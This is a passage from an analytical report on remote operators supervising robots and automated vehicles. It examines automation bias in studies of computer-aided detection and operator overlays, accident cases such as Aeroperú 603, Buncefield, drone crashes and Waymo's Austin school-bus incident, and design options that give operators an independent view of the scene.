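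It is often reasonable for an operator to treat a missing detection box as evidence that no person is there, but this habit becomes dangerous when the lens is dirty. Suppose an operator sees a faint shape and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is a person. The detector puts a box around 95% of people and 5% of harmless shapes, so if no box appears, the chance that the shape is a person falls to about 2%. If mud on the lens means that the detector now finds only 20% of people, a missing box lowers the chance only to about 27%, even though the operator sees the same unboxed shape.

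A later analysis of 5,839 reports by clinicians in the earlier trial, also described in the chapter, examined which feature on the X-ray had led to each decision. When clinicians used the computer, they were less likely to notice the cancers it had not marked, or to judge them malignant. About 13.5% of the correct recalls, with or without the computer, were for a feature that wasn't the cancer. Tests of remote operators can also count a response as correct when it was made for the wrong reason. If the operator stops for a phantom box and a real pedestrian happens to be nearby, a test that records only whether the robot stopped will count the pedestrian as detected.

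### A larger trial with no average effect

The earlier trial was better designed to measure the effect of the marks. Fifty clinicians read 180 cases, including 60 cancers, once with the computer's output and once without, at least a week apart. On average, the output did not significantly improve or worsen their decisions.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, looked at the cancers on which the same clinician made different decisions with and without the computer's output. When the computer was wrong, the decision made with its output was worse 89 times and better 73 times. When it was right, the decision was worse 113 times and better 147 times. The difference between these patterns was statistically significant (p = 0.027), so the average had hidden some influence in both directions.

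However, the harm was small. The computer was wrong on about 15 cancers, which gives roughly 750 pairs of decisions, so a net loss of 16 correct decisions is about 2 percentage points. In the follow-up experiment, the loss was 18 points on the cancers that its computer missed. The 2-point figure is probably the better estimate for ordinary use, because each clinician in the trial served as their own comparison. But each set of 60 cases in the trial had only one or two completely unmarked cancers, the kind that had the largest losses in the follow-up. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the cases most relevant to a silent perception failure.

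Correct marks also helped less than they could have. Without the computer, the clinicians missed 24.7% of cancers. If they had acted on every correct mark and still found every cancer they had found without the computer, they would have missed 14.3%. They still missed some cancers that the computer had marked, perhaps because so many of its other marks were false. Similarly, a robot operator may not act on a correct box on the screen.

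Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the trial to find out which clinicians the computer helped. When they had the computer's output, the 44 clinicians who were less able to tell cancers from healthy cases recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, while the six best clinicians recalled 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7).

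The second result would worry a company that relies on its best operators, but the evidence for it is weak. There were only about 90 decisions in each condition, and the researchers drew the boundaries between the groups after seeing the data. They also picked the six best clinicians partly on their results without the computer, so some of the fall may reflect good luck in that session. The researchers argue against this explanation because a clinician's overall skill was not significantly correlated with the share of cancers recalled, but the correlation came close (p = 0.08). They also found no significant effect when they separated correctly marked cancers from the others, so they couldn't attribute the harm to wrong marks alone. Still, a study of spelling and grammar checkers similarly found that errors the software failed to flag harmed the work of skilled writers more than that of less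 skilled ones.

Research on newer AI advice is also mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did something close to their real work, the evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent. The survey suggests that many participants had little incentive to check the AI's recommendations properly.

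Remote operators are trained and have a stake in the result, so they may resist bad advice better than online workers do. But they have less time than someone reviewing a written recommendation, and an operator watching hours of uneventful video gets little reward for checking every unmarked part of the picture. The clinicians in the mammography studies were experts doing familiar work, and the effect of bad advice on them still ranged from barely detectable to large.

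### Boxes on a remote operator's video

Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance*, tested overlays on a remote-assistance task. In a simulator, 37 drivers acted as remote assistants for an automated shuttle bus that had stopped at a junction because it had lost contact with the traffic lights. They had to choose a gap in the oncoming traffic and press a button to let the shuttle turn left. Some turns were in fog with 25 metres of visibility. On half the turns, the display drew three-dimensional boxes around the relevant cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

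In fog, the boxes cut the average collision score from 0.41 to 0.11, about the same as in clear weather. A single score could exceed 1, so these figures aren't the share of turns that ended in a collision. The average distance to the nearest oncoming vehicle rose from about 19 to 26 metres. Participants rated the mental demand of the foggy turns at 12.5 on a 21-point scale with the boxes and 17.6 without them.

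Across all conditions, participants took about 28 seconds to decide with boxes and 23 without. They may have waited until they had accounted for every road user, which would be good. The boxes may also have given them more to look at. Schrank and colleagues suggest tracking eye movements to find out.

This is strong evidence that correct boxes help people in fog. But the experiment never tested missing or misplaced boxes, so it can't show whether participants would have turned into the path of an unboxed cyclist. Participants' ratings of their own situation awareness in fog more than doubled when they had boxes, and an operator who trusted an incomplete set of boxes might feel just as well informed.

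Schrank and colleagues also describe an earlier online study by the same research group, in which lidar points, coloured by type of object, were laid over video of real driving. In poor visibility, viewers did better with the overlay on an objective measure of situation awareness. In both experiments, the overlay could add information that the foggy picture lacked, which isn't possible for a box drawn by software that has only the same picture.

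The operator's role matters too. In the shuttle experiment, the vehicle waited until a person decided it should go. Someone monitoring a robot that is already driving itself has a different job, because the robot can respond to the hazards it detects. The same overlay could improve performance in one job and weaken it in the other.

| | Without overlay | With overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Operator misses, among hazards the software detects | 8% | 1% |
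| Operator misses, among hazards the software misses | 30% | 50% |
| Operator misses overall, if the software misses 2% of hazards | 8.4% | 2.0% |
| Risk reduction factor when the operator backs up the robot | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The overlay cuts missed hazards by about three-quarters for a remote driver who makes every decision. However, it makes a monitor less effective as a backup to the robot, because only the hazards in the second row need the monitor's help. A company that tested the overlay on ordinary scenes would see the improvement and could easily miss the harm to monitoring.

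### When the operator edits the robot's perception

In the schemes so far, the operator may copy the robot's error, whereas in perception modification an operator's error can become the robot's. The operator draws a polygon around a doubtful object to tell the vehicle that it can drive there. Feiler and Diermeyer make a reasonable case for this approach in *The Perception Modification Concept to Free the Path of An Automated Vehicle*. Developers set detectors to overlook as few real objects as possible, which produces more detections of things that aren't there or don't matter, such as steam from a drain cover. If the planner can't find a way forward although one exists, the fault probably lies in perception, and correcting it should take less effort than steering the vehicle remotely.

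Separate software between perception and planning makes the correction by tagging every detection inside the polygon as "ignored". The vehicle stays still while the display shows which detections the change affects and what path the vehicle would take. It drives once the operator confirms. Its perception works as usual outside the marked area.

If the operator removes a real obstacle, the planner receives a false description of the road and may drive the vehicle into the obstacle. This could happen on a dark road where lidar has correctly detected someone in a black coat but the video shows only darkness. The operator sees an apparently empty box, concludes that the detection is false, and deletes it. A vehicle can normally reject bad guidance that conflicts with its own perception, but it can't do so here because the operator has overruled that perception. A separate emergency brake could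 still stop the vehicle if it doesn't use the edited data.

An area that is clear when the operator marks it may also become obstructed later. Feiler and Diermeyer make the operator responsible for watching the area and withdrawing the mark if something enters it, and they recommend limiting the vehicle's speed. Suppose the video takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, the operator needs 1.5 seconds to react and the command takes 0.05 seconds to return. The vehicle then travels about 8 metres before it begins to brake at 10 miles an hour, but less than 2 metres at 2 miles an hour, so the method's safety depends largely on a strict speed limit.

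The researchers tested the concept in simulation on five cases. Three involved phantom objects with nothing behind them, a fourth had a phantom one metre in front of a real object, and the fifth had a correctly detected object. They report that the operator could free the vehicle from unnecessary stops and recognised when a stop was justified. The fourth case is the most relevant to safety, since a polygon drawn slightly too long would remove both the phantom and the real object. But these were feasibility tests, and they did not measure how often operators make that mistake or how poor video affects them. Kerbl and Diermeyer (2026) have since extended the concept in *How to Assist the Perception of Automated Vehicles Remotely*. Before anyone uses it in traffic, it needs trials in which some apparent phantoms are real objects.

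### When an overlay helps

An overlay can reveal the robot's error if it visibly conflicts with a clear image. A box around empty tarmac stands out, and so does the label "statue" on someone who is walking. A missing box is much harder to notice, because the operator must first find the pedestrian unaided. Showing the planned path can help, because a line that runs straight through a pedestrian shows that the software hasn't taken that person into account. The path also draws the operator's eye to the part of the road where a missed hazard matters most. An operator with only plain video might see the pedestrian and assume that the robot had detected them too.

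*Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether displays of the vehicle's detections help remote assistants to understand the vehicle and predict what it will do. Better understanding should make some errors easier to spot, which is a good reason to show operators some of the robot's interpretation. However, an operator can understand why a robot is driving on and still fail to see the person in front of it.

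Overlays are most likely to help when they carry information from a sensor that still works in the current conditions, and when the operator makes the decision rather than serving as a backup to the robot. The operator also needs a clear view of the plain image and enough time to search it. Lower workload improves safety only if the operator uses the spare attention to look at the rest of the scene.

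Clutter is another problem. Kuczma and colleagues warn that irrelevant information can overload operators and make errors more likely, which is a good reason to draw boxes only around the road users that matter. But software that selects them can leave out a pedestrian it has detected correctly, and the operator may read that missing box as reassurance too.

Teaching operators about the software's mistakes may not remove the bias. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, people who knew why an automated aid made errors trusted it more, and followed its advice more often, than people who didn't know. An explanation can make a fault seem under control. Operators probably need more specific knowledge, such as that the detector often misses crouching people in low sun, to know when to recheck an empty part of the screen.

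## What do accident investigations show about people misled by a machine's own data?

Accident investigators have to reconstruct what people saw, which the researchers in the mammography experiments knew exactly. They also need to find out what the machine sensed, whether the people and the machine relied on the same source, and whether anyone had better information. Investigators in aviation and the oil industry have answered these questions most fully, so the clearest cases come from outside robotics. Public reports about robotaxi operators are newer and less detailed, and they seldom record what was on the operator's screen.

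### The controller who read back the aircraft's own error

Shortly before 1 a.m. on 2 October 1996, an Aeroperú Boeing 757 took off from Lima for Santiago with tape over its static ports. These small openings in the fuselage let the aircraft measure outside air pressure, which falls with height. It uses this pressure to calculate both its altitude and its airspeed. Maintenance staff had left the tape on, and nobody noticed it before take-off, according to the official findings reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

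The crew realised during take-off that the altimeters weren't responding. They declared an emergency and asked the controller in Lima to confirm their altitude by radar, but the radar measured only the aircraft's position. According to a digest of 1996 press reports by the computer scientist Peter Ladkin, the altitude on the controller's screen came from the aircraft's transponder, a radio that replies to the radar, and the transponder got it from the static ports. The check must have seemed independent, since the controller was on the ground with separate equipment.

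The pilots and the controller could therefore agree on an altitude that was thousands of feet wrong. The aircraft hit the sea 29 minutes after take-off, killing all 70 people on board. Searchers recovered altimeters stuck at more than 9,000 feet, according to RVS's *The Aeroperu B757 Accident*.

*B752, en-route, vicinity Chancay Peru, 1996*, a summary of the official investigation, shows that the altimeters themselves worked. Extra altimeters offer little protection when the air pressure reaching them is wrong. The summary says the tape covered all the static ports, whereas RVS mentions only those on the left side, but both attribute the false readings to the tape.

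The controller's screen showed both correct and false information. Radar supplied the aircraft's position, and the controller could give an approximate speed, neither of which depended on the static ports. The speed disagreed with the cockpit instruments, but the false altitude matched them, which probably made it more convincing. This is an inference, because the cockpit recording contains what the pilots said but can't show how much weight they gave to each number.

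How much the controller could help depended on the fault. If one cockpit altimeter had jammed, the transponder would probably still have sent the right altitude, and the controller could have corrected the pilots. But with tape over the ports, the transponder's altitude was wrong too, so even an attentive controller would have read back the wrong number.

The aircraft's radio altimeters measured height independently by bouncing radio waves off the surface below, so the tape couldn't affect them. As the aircraft descended, they triggered correct warnings that it was too close to the surface, but the crew did not act on them. Tests after the accident showed that the radio altimeters and the warning system had worked normally.

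By then the crew were dealing with many other alarms, some of them false. Ladkin's digest describes the stick shaker, which warns that an aircraft is close to losing lift, going off along with the overspeed warning. The official investigators concluded that the conflicting warnings had distracted the crew from the correct ones. To benefit from the radio altimeters, the pilots would have had to work out during the emergency which alarms depended on the static ports. In daylight they could have looked out of the window, but they were over the sea at night and could see nothing outside.

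### Three alarms on one gauge

At the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, control-room supervisors relied on gauges to monitor how full the tanks were. On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol from a pipeline began to flow into Tank 912. At 3:05 the next morning, the tank's gauge stuck, and the level on the supervisors' screen stopped rising while petrol continued to flow in. According to *Buncefield*, the official account by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators of major industrial hazards, the gauge also controlled three alarms set at different levels. None of the alarms sounded because the reading never reached any of those levels.

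The supervisors usually relied on the alarms to know when to act. At 5:37 petrol began to spill from the top of the tank, and a vapour cloud spread beyond the site. It exploded just after six o'clock, injuring more than 40 people. One stuck gauge had defeated three alarms and a watchful supervisor, which a diagram of the depot's protections might have shown as four layers.

At the pipeline's earlier flow rate of 550 cubic metres an hour, about 1.4 million litres would have entered Tank 912 while its display stood still. A supervisor watching the reading might have suspected a fault, much as a remote operator might notice a frozen picture from a moving robot. But the screen could show the full status of only one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack.

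The supervisors also had no independent figure to compare with the gauge. Their equipment did not show how fast petrol was flowing through that pipeline, or whether it was flowing at all. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. The gauge software had a function that could compare a tank's intended movement with its actual movement and raise an alarm if they differed. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, it appears that nobody had set this function up correctly for Tank 912, and the operators had not been using it.

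A separate high-level switch, which didn't use the gauge, should have stopped the flow automatically. If the tank's floating lid rose too high, it would lift a weight and trigger the switch. But the switch had a test lever that could drop into a position where the switch no longer worked, unless a padlock held the lever in place. The contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, so they didn't fit it. A technician could test the switch successfully and then disable it by leaving the lever unsecured.

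The switch sensed independently of the gauge, but the same contractor installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the same site managers oversaw both. The gauge had stuck 14 times in a little over three months, and neither the contractor nor the managers found out why. The regulators blame these management failures for both faults. This suggests that the two protections were less independent than their separate sensors made them appear, although one accident can't show by how much. A company that gives its remote operators an extra camera could have the same problem if one team cleans, tests and updates both cameras.

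Members of the public and tanker drivers eventually warned the depot's staff. They had seen the vapour cloud for themselves.

### Two uncrewed aircraft with false airspeed

The crash of a ScanEagle X200, a 23-kilogram survey drone, in Queensland on 9 January 2019 is closer to the case of a robot and its remote operator. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Collision with terrain involving an Insitu ScanEagle X200 unmanned aircraft system* (2019) reports that grease and debris from a rubber seal had partly blocked the pitot tube, which measures the pressure of oncoming air to help determine airspeed.

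The autopilot's target airspeed was 53 knots. Soon after launch its airspeed reading reached 70 knots, so it raised the nose sharply to slow down. The aircraft was actually flying too slowly for such a steep climb, and it stalled, meaning its wings stopped producing enough lift. It lost 579 feet before it recovered.

Two pilots sat in a ground control station, where the airspeed display depended on the same blocked tube. They had no stick to move the control surfaces and could only give the autopilot target positions, altitudes and speeds. The autopilot relied on the false airspeed to carry out those commands. One bad measurement therefore affected the machine's decisions, the pilots' display and their usual means of control.

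Two ground crew members outside had better information. They saw the aircraft stall and immediately told the pilot over their headsets. Their view of the aircraft provided an independent check until it flew out of sight.

The ground station also detected the stall and warned of a failed airspeed sensor at about the time the aircraft recovered. The pilots began an emergency checklist that used other autopilot settings to work around the bad airspeed readings. Before they could regain control, the aircraft stalled again, recovered about 150 feet above the ground, stalled a third time and crashed. The ATSB's timings imply that roughly two minutes passed between the sensor warning and the crash.

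The false airspeed caused the stalls, but the display may not have misled the pilots in flight, because they had been told both that the aircraft was stalling and that the sensor had failed. They may instead have run out of time. They recalled that their training had covered airspeed failure less than other emergencies.

The crew had missed better opportunities before launch. During a pressure test, the airspeed reading crept up by about 10 knots, which can indicate a blockage. When the test ended, a pilot remarked that the reading was "slow to release", another sign of a blockage, but the ground crew member who heard the remark did not know what it meant. The ground station's check then showed the airspeed rising while the aircraft sat on the ground. The crew were outside at a briefing, and when they came back the screen did not show what had happened.

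Remote assistants could easily miss a warning in the same way. An assistant who opens a robot's video after a request sees the current picture and may never learn that the camera reported a fault a minute earlier unless the system keeps the warning on display.

A Watchkeeper, a British military drone, crashed into the sea off Wales on 3 February 2017 during a trial of its de-icing system. According to Janes, the official inquiry found that ice in the pitot head had disrupted the flight controls until the aircraft stalled. The crew had spent much of the flight looking for icing conditions, but the aircraft never indicated any.

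The Defence Safety Authority (2019) describes how the aircraft issued repeated warnings about its air data units, then pitched up and down for about ten minutes before it crashed. It was performing protective manoeuvres, which its software starts when certain readings pass preset limits. The aircraft accepts no commands from the ground during these manoeuvres. This makes sense if the pilot has made a mistake and the readings are right, but if the readings are wrong, the software may protect the aircraft from a danger that doesn't exist, and the pilot can't intervene until the manoeuvre ends.

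A remotely driven vehicle under shared control can also override its operator. The Watchkeeper crash is a reason to ask what happens when the vehicle's controller receives false data and the operator notices. Such controllers may still prevent many more accidents than they cause.

### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up students on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. There was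 no crash.

The car's software correctly flagged a possible problem, stopped and requested human input, so this was not a silent perception failure. A person then dismissed the correct warning, a kind of error that the covariance formula leaves out.

The preliminary report doesn't say what the agent saw, so nobody can yet tell whether a common cause was involved. Poor video could have hidden the signals. If the agent looked at a single frame, the flashing lights might have been dark at that instant, although the stop arms should still have been visible. Passing traffic could also have blocked the view. While the Waymo car was stopped, three cars drove past in the lane between it and the bus.

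The wording of the question may also have contributed. It asked about two things at once, so "No" could have meant that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals weren't active. Or the agent may have misread a clear picture or pressed the wrong button. Of these possible causes, only a problem with the camera or its view of the bus would be shared with the car's software.

Five other vehicles also passed the bus, presumably driven by people who could see it directly. Some of these drivers may have noticed the signals and ignored them, or not known that the law applied to them. Since a direct view didn't lead them to stop, the agent's wrong answer is weak evidence that the agent had a poor view.

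The bus had its own cameras, which Austin's school district had fitted to all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News. By late January 2026, the district had used footage from these cameras to document 23 illegal passes by Waymo cars, Education Week (2026) reported. The footage is independent evidence of what the bus was doing. It can't show what was on the agent's screen, and there is no sign that the agent could have viewed it at the time.

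The bus cameras are unusually useful because they record a violation whether or not the car asked for help. If Waymo published its request logs for these incidents, outsiders could see how many of the violations followed a human check. They still couldn't calculate how often agents give a wrong answer, because a list of violations omits the cases in which an agent answered correctly and the car stayed put.

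The NTSB has not yet published a probable cause. It has added another illegal pass, on 25 March 2026, to the same investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would appear in early 2027 at the soonest.

NHTSA is examining whether Waymo's software remedy worked. It opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The defect could make a car slow or stop for a school bus and then pass it. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) mentions the Michigan agent's involvement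 when describing the inquiry. But the NTSB's preliminary report describes an agent's answer only for 12 January, so it would be a mistake to treat the other violations as operator errors.

### Tesla's remote-driving collisions

Tesla has reported three low-speed collisions that happened while a remote operator was driving, all described in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows*. In July 2025 an operator driving a car in Austin turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. In January 2026, also in Austin, an operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 miles an hour. In May 2026 an operator was helping a car out of a dead-end road in Houston and hit a tree stump at 2 miles an hour.

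In each case the automated system needed help, and a remote operator then drove the car into something. These collisions show that remote operators make driving errors, but not that they fail to notice hazards the robot has missed. Nobody has said publicly whether the car's software detected the fence, the barricade or the stump.

The causes are also unclear. An operator may not have seen the obstacle, or may have seen it and misjudged the distance. Video delay could have contributed. With a delay like Motional's, a car at 8 or 9 miles an hour would travel a little over a metre before the operator saw a change in the scene, but Tesla has withheld its delay figures.

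Tesla described the stump in the Houston collision as "hidden", which could mean several things. If grass covered it, the cameras may have recorded nothing recognisable, and the software would have had no better chance of detecting it than the operator. They would have shared that limitation, but someone standing beside the car might also have missed the stump. If the stump was outside the camera view the operator had chosen, the software may still have had an image of it.

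In both Austin collisions, Tesla had a safety monitor on board and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The monitor's account of how visible the barricade was through the windscreen could help investigators a great deal. If it was obvious there but indistinct on the operator's screen, the video was probably to blame. If it was obvious on the screen too, investigators should look at the operator's attention, controls and training. In its public narrative of the barricade collision, Tesla says only that the monitor requested support and was present.

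Electrek notes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, which is bound to be true because an intervention that ends safely doesn't produce a crash report. Three collisions would be alarming after 10 interventions and much less so after 10,000, but Tesla doesn't publish the total number of interventions.

A search of the federal data could easily miss a crash involving a teleoperator. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026) reproduces Tesla's filing on the barricade collision. According to the filing's narrative, a teleoperator had taken control, but the entry for the type of driver or operator is "None", and another field lists the automated system as engaged. The system may have been engaged until shortly before the collision, which could explain the second entry. According to Electrek, the Houston report was the first of Tesla's 22 to list the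 operator type as remote.

### What an investigator would need

To establish a common cause, an investigator would need the image the robot's software received, the picture on the operator's screen at the same moment, and an independent view of the scene. If a pedestrian is clearly visible in the independent view but missing from both the software's image and the operator's screen, the information was lost before the video was split between the software and the operator. If the pedestrian is in the software's image but not on the screen, the investigator should examine the network and the display. If the pedestrian is in both, the operator either overlooked them or saw them and made the wrong decision.

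The recording has to show exactly what the operator saw, including the chosen camera, any detection boxes or planned path, and the effects of compression and delay. A full-quality file from the car is a poor substitute because it may clearly show a pedestrian who was only a grey smudge on the operator's screen. It also can't show whether a missing box encouraged automation bias.

The table compares these needs with the NTSB's preliminary report on Austin and the public accounts of Tesla's three collisions.

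| Record | What it would help to settle | Austin school bus | Tesla collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's list of detected objects | Whether the software had found the hazard | Not given, though the question shows that the car suspected a school bus | Not given |
| The operator's screen as displayed | Whether the operator could have seen the hazard | Not given | Not given |
| Video delay and quality | Whether the connection contributed | Not given | Not given |
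| The request and the reply, with times | Whether the question was clear and the operator had time to check | Wording given, but no exact times | Reason for the request given only in general terms |
| An independent view of the scene | What was really there | Cameras on the bus | A safety monitor in the two Austin collisions, but no detailed account from either |
| The number of similar requests that ended safely | How often operators make this kind of error | Not given | Not given |

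After investigating two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system, the NTSB called for requirements on crash data recording in partly automated cars (NTSB Finds Automation Overreliance Contributed to Two Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes). Those cars had drivers on board, so a recorder designed for them could capture the vehicle's speed, braking and sensor data without recording what a remote operator's screen showed.

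Companies' own accounts may also be incomplete. After a Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, the company's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging.

Events without a crash need recording too. The Austin car hit nothing, and the incident might have attracted little attention without the school bus's cameras. A delivery robot that passes within inches of a child after its operator approves the route may leave no evidence unless the company saves the recording or a passer-by complains.

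Wherever possible, a copy of the record should be stored away from the robot. Searchers never found the main wreck of the Watchkeeper, so investigators did not have the data on its onboard computer. They relied partly on flight data and voice recordings saved at the ground control station. They also had mobile phone footage that ground crew took of the displays in a nearby monitoring room once they realised the aircraft was in trouble. A robotaxi company should be able to save the operator's view directly, because it already passes through the company's own computers.

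## Which design changes give the operator independent information?

An operator gains independent information when part of what they see or hear reaches them by a route that the robot's fault can't affect. The Aeroperú jet's radio altimeters worked this way because they measured height without using the taped-over ports. Adding equipment doesn't guarantee such a route. Researchers have tried several of the changes below on robots or in simulators, but they have rarely tested them with hazards that the robot had already missed, so the benefits are partly inferred from which faults each change removes.

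### A separate sensor for the operator

The most direct change is to give the operator a separate camera that the perception software doesn't use. A cracked lens, failing sensor or overactive noise filter in the perception camera then doesn't affect the operator's picture. Fog, darkness and low sun still affect both cameras, and a parked van can block both views.

The benefit depends on what the two cameras still share. If they sit behind one window, a single patch of mud can cover both. A knock to a shared bracket turns both, and the failure of a shared power supply can switch both off. If they share a tank of washer fluid, both stay dirty when it runs out. The operator's camera therefore needs its own mount, power and cleaning, and should preferably be far enough from the robot's camera that one splash is unlikely to hit both. Shared maintenance can defeat even separate hardware, as the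 separate level switch at Buncefield showed.

The network may be a bigger constraint than the price of the camera. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* puts one camera's video at 8 megabits a second. A test car driving around Minneapolis could upload 47 to 78 megabits a second on average, depending on the mobile carrier. Streaming from one camera was feasible most of the time, but occasional long delays were still a safety concern. Streaming from several cameras and a lidar together would probably strain the network.

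A different kind of sensor removes more of the shared failures. A thermal camera detects the heat that people and engines give off, so it works without street lights. Ordinary glass blocks the infrared light it needs, so the camera needs its own window. It still can't see around corners, and a person may be hard to distinguish from pavement that the sun has warmed to skin temperature. In the invented delivery-robot example, a separate sensor of this kind raised the risk reduction factor from 2.9 to about 25, but nobody has published a measured figure for a working robot.

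Lidar and radar also work in the dark, but people find their output harder to read. In an obstacle-course experiment by Kuczma and colleagues, participants rated the usability of lidar alone at 51 out of 100, cameras alone at 65, and a display combining both at 78. They hit an average of 1.9 obstacles per lap with lidar alone, 1.5 with cameras and 1.6 with both, though these differences were not statistically significant. They stopped about 27 centimetres from a marked line when they had lidar, with or without cameras, and 45 centimetres from it with cameras alone. Lidar therefore looks more useful for judging distance than for recognising what is there.

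Raw lidar data is also too large to send. A 64-beam lidar produces 277 megabits a second, several times the average upload speed in Minneapolis. *CoInfra* (2025) describes a network of roadside sensors in Canada that cut each lidar scan to 30 to 40 kilobytes by removing the points on the ground. The reduced scans arrived in 44 milliseconds on average.

A designer who adds a thermal camera to the operator's view must decide whether the robot should use it too. If it does, the robot will miss fewer pedestrians, but a larger share of those it still misses will be invisible to the thermal camera. The operator then adds less protection, although the robot and operator together may still be safer. Reducing the number of hazards that both miss matters more than keeping the operator independent.

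If the robot's software and the operator both use the thermal camera, the operator should see its image before the software merges it with other sensor data. Weast points out that developers traditionally combine cameras, radar and lidar into one sensing channel that relies on all of them. The sensors overlap, but a fault in one can spoil the combined result. An operator who sees only that result loses the benefit of having different sensors.

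### Views from outside the robot

A camera placed away from the robot can show what is behind the parked van, which no extra sensor on the robot can reliably do. Nuclear and underwater robotics have used external cameras for years. During the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident, operators sent PackBot robots into the plant in pairs so that one could film the other as it worked door handles and valves, according to *Best Viewpoints for External Robots or Sensors Assisting Other Robots*, a project page from Robin Murphy's robotics group at Texas A&M University.

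The same page describes a 2014 accident in which an experienced operator declined to use an assistant robot for a second view and couldn't see that an iRobot Warrior was about to attempt something it couldn't complete. The accident damaged the Warrior, which had cost more than $500,000. At 150 kilograms, it was too heavy for the other robots to remove whole, so they had to drive around it until one of them could be modified to take it apart.

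An assistant robot can also cause an accident. During the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, an underwater robot that had just fitted a cap to the leaking well bumped into the robot observing it and then hit the cap. Crews took several days to remove, repair and refit the cap. The Japanese Atomic Energy Agency told Murphy's group that its operators constantly try to avoid using assistant robots. Two operators struggle to coordinate the view, and a single operator finds controlling both robots frustrating.

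Dufek, Xiao and Murphy (2020), in *Best Viewpoints for External Robots or Sensors Assisting Other Robots*, measured how much the outside camera's position affects operators' performance. In a simulator, 31 experienced operators each controlled one of two common bomb-disposal robots. They saw a small picture from the robot's front camera and a large outside view from one of 30 positions on a dome around the task. The researchers grouped neighbouring positions that gave similar results, then compared the best group with a poor one. They counted collisions and falls as errors.

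| Task | Good views: time and average errors | Poor views: time and average errors | Total runs from the poor views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a block without hitting its neighbours | 21 seconds, 0.08 | 25 seconds, 0.61 | 33 |
| Drive through a narrow gap | 21 seconds, 0 | 27 seconds, 1.2 | 12 |
| Pick up a cylinder and drop it in a bin | 30 seconds, 0 | 49 seconds, 0.5 | 6 |
| Cross a ridge without falling | 23 seconds, 0 | 57 seconds, 5 | 1 |

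Dufek and colleagues summarise this as 14% to 59% less time and 87% to 100% fewer errors. The largest time saving depends on a single run from the worst position for crossing the ridge, so it deserves little weight. The researchers also used the same runs both to form the groups and to rank them, which tends to exaggerate the gap between best and worst. The block-touching result is the most reliable because it has the most runs.

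Everyone in this experiment had an outside view, so the results show that a good view beats a bad one, but not how much either improves on having none. *Tethered Aerial Visual Assistance* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged more accurately whether a robot could reach an object when they could use a virtual external camera. Both experiments concern handling objects and moving through tight spaces, and neither tested whether an outside view helps an operator notice a person the robot has missed.

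An assistant that positions itself would remove some of the extra work. In *Aerial-Ground collaborative sensing*, Gawel, Lin and colleagues (2018) built a drone that follows a ground robot and films it from above without a pilot, and demonstrated it in a disused industrial hall in Italy. Its battery lasts about 15 minutes, so continuous coverage would need several drones or a power cable.

The drone also depends partly on the ground robots. It locates each robot using that robot's estimate of its own position, and when the drone moves between robots, it corrects its position estimate to match theirs. A large error in a ground robot's map could therefore send the drone to the wrong place. Once the drone is close, it finds the robot by sight, and in tests it could correct for being 1.2 metres off. The drone and the ground robot also send video over the same Wi-Fi network, so one network failure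 can cut off both views.

A second viewpoint doesn't protect against conditions that affect the whole area. At Fukushima, humid air fogged a PackBot's camera inside the No. 2 reactor building, according to Scientific American's *Robot measures radiation at Fukishima Daiichi site, verdict unclear*. A second PackBot's camera could easily have fogged up in the same air.

### How much roadside sensors add

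The best figures for road vehicles come from *CoInfra*'s roundabout, where eight roadside units carried lidar and cameras. An automated shuttle bus and the roadside units all recorded data as the bus drove through. The researchers counted a pedestrian or cyclist as visible if at least 10 lidar points landed on them, and a vehicle as visible if at least 30 landed on it.

The shuttle's own lidar failed this test for 34% of pedestrians and cyclists within 30 metres. The roadside lidars alone recovered 57% of those and 98.9% of the vehicles the shuttle missed. In one recording, a light pole and a sign hid a pedestrian from the shuttle, but the elevated roadside sensors detected the pedestrian clearly.

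The published percentages also provide a check on independence. The last column below gives the conditional miss rate, with the roadside sensors standing in for the operator.

| Road users near the shuttle | Roadside miss rate overall | Roadside miss rate when the shuttle missed them |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians and cyclists within 30 metres | 29% | 43% |
| Vehicles within 30 metres | 0.4% | 1.1% |
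| Pedestrians and cyclists crossing, shuttle in the roundabout | 7% | 2% |
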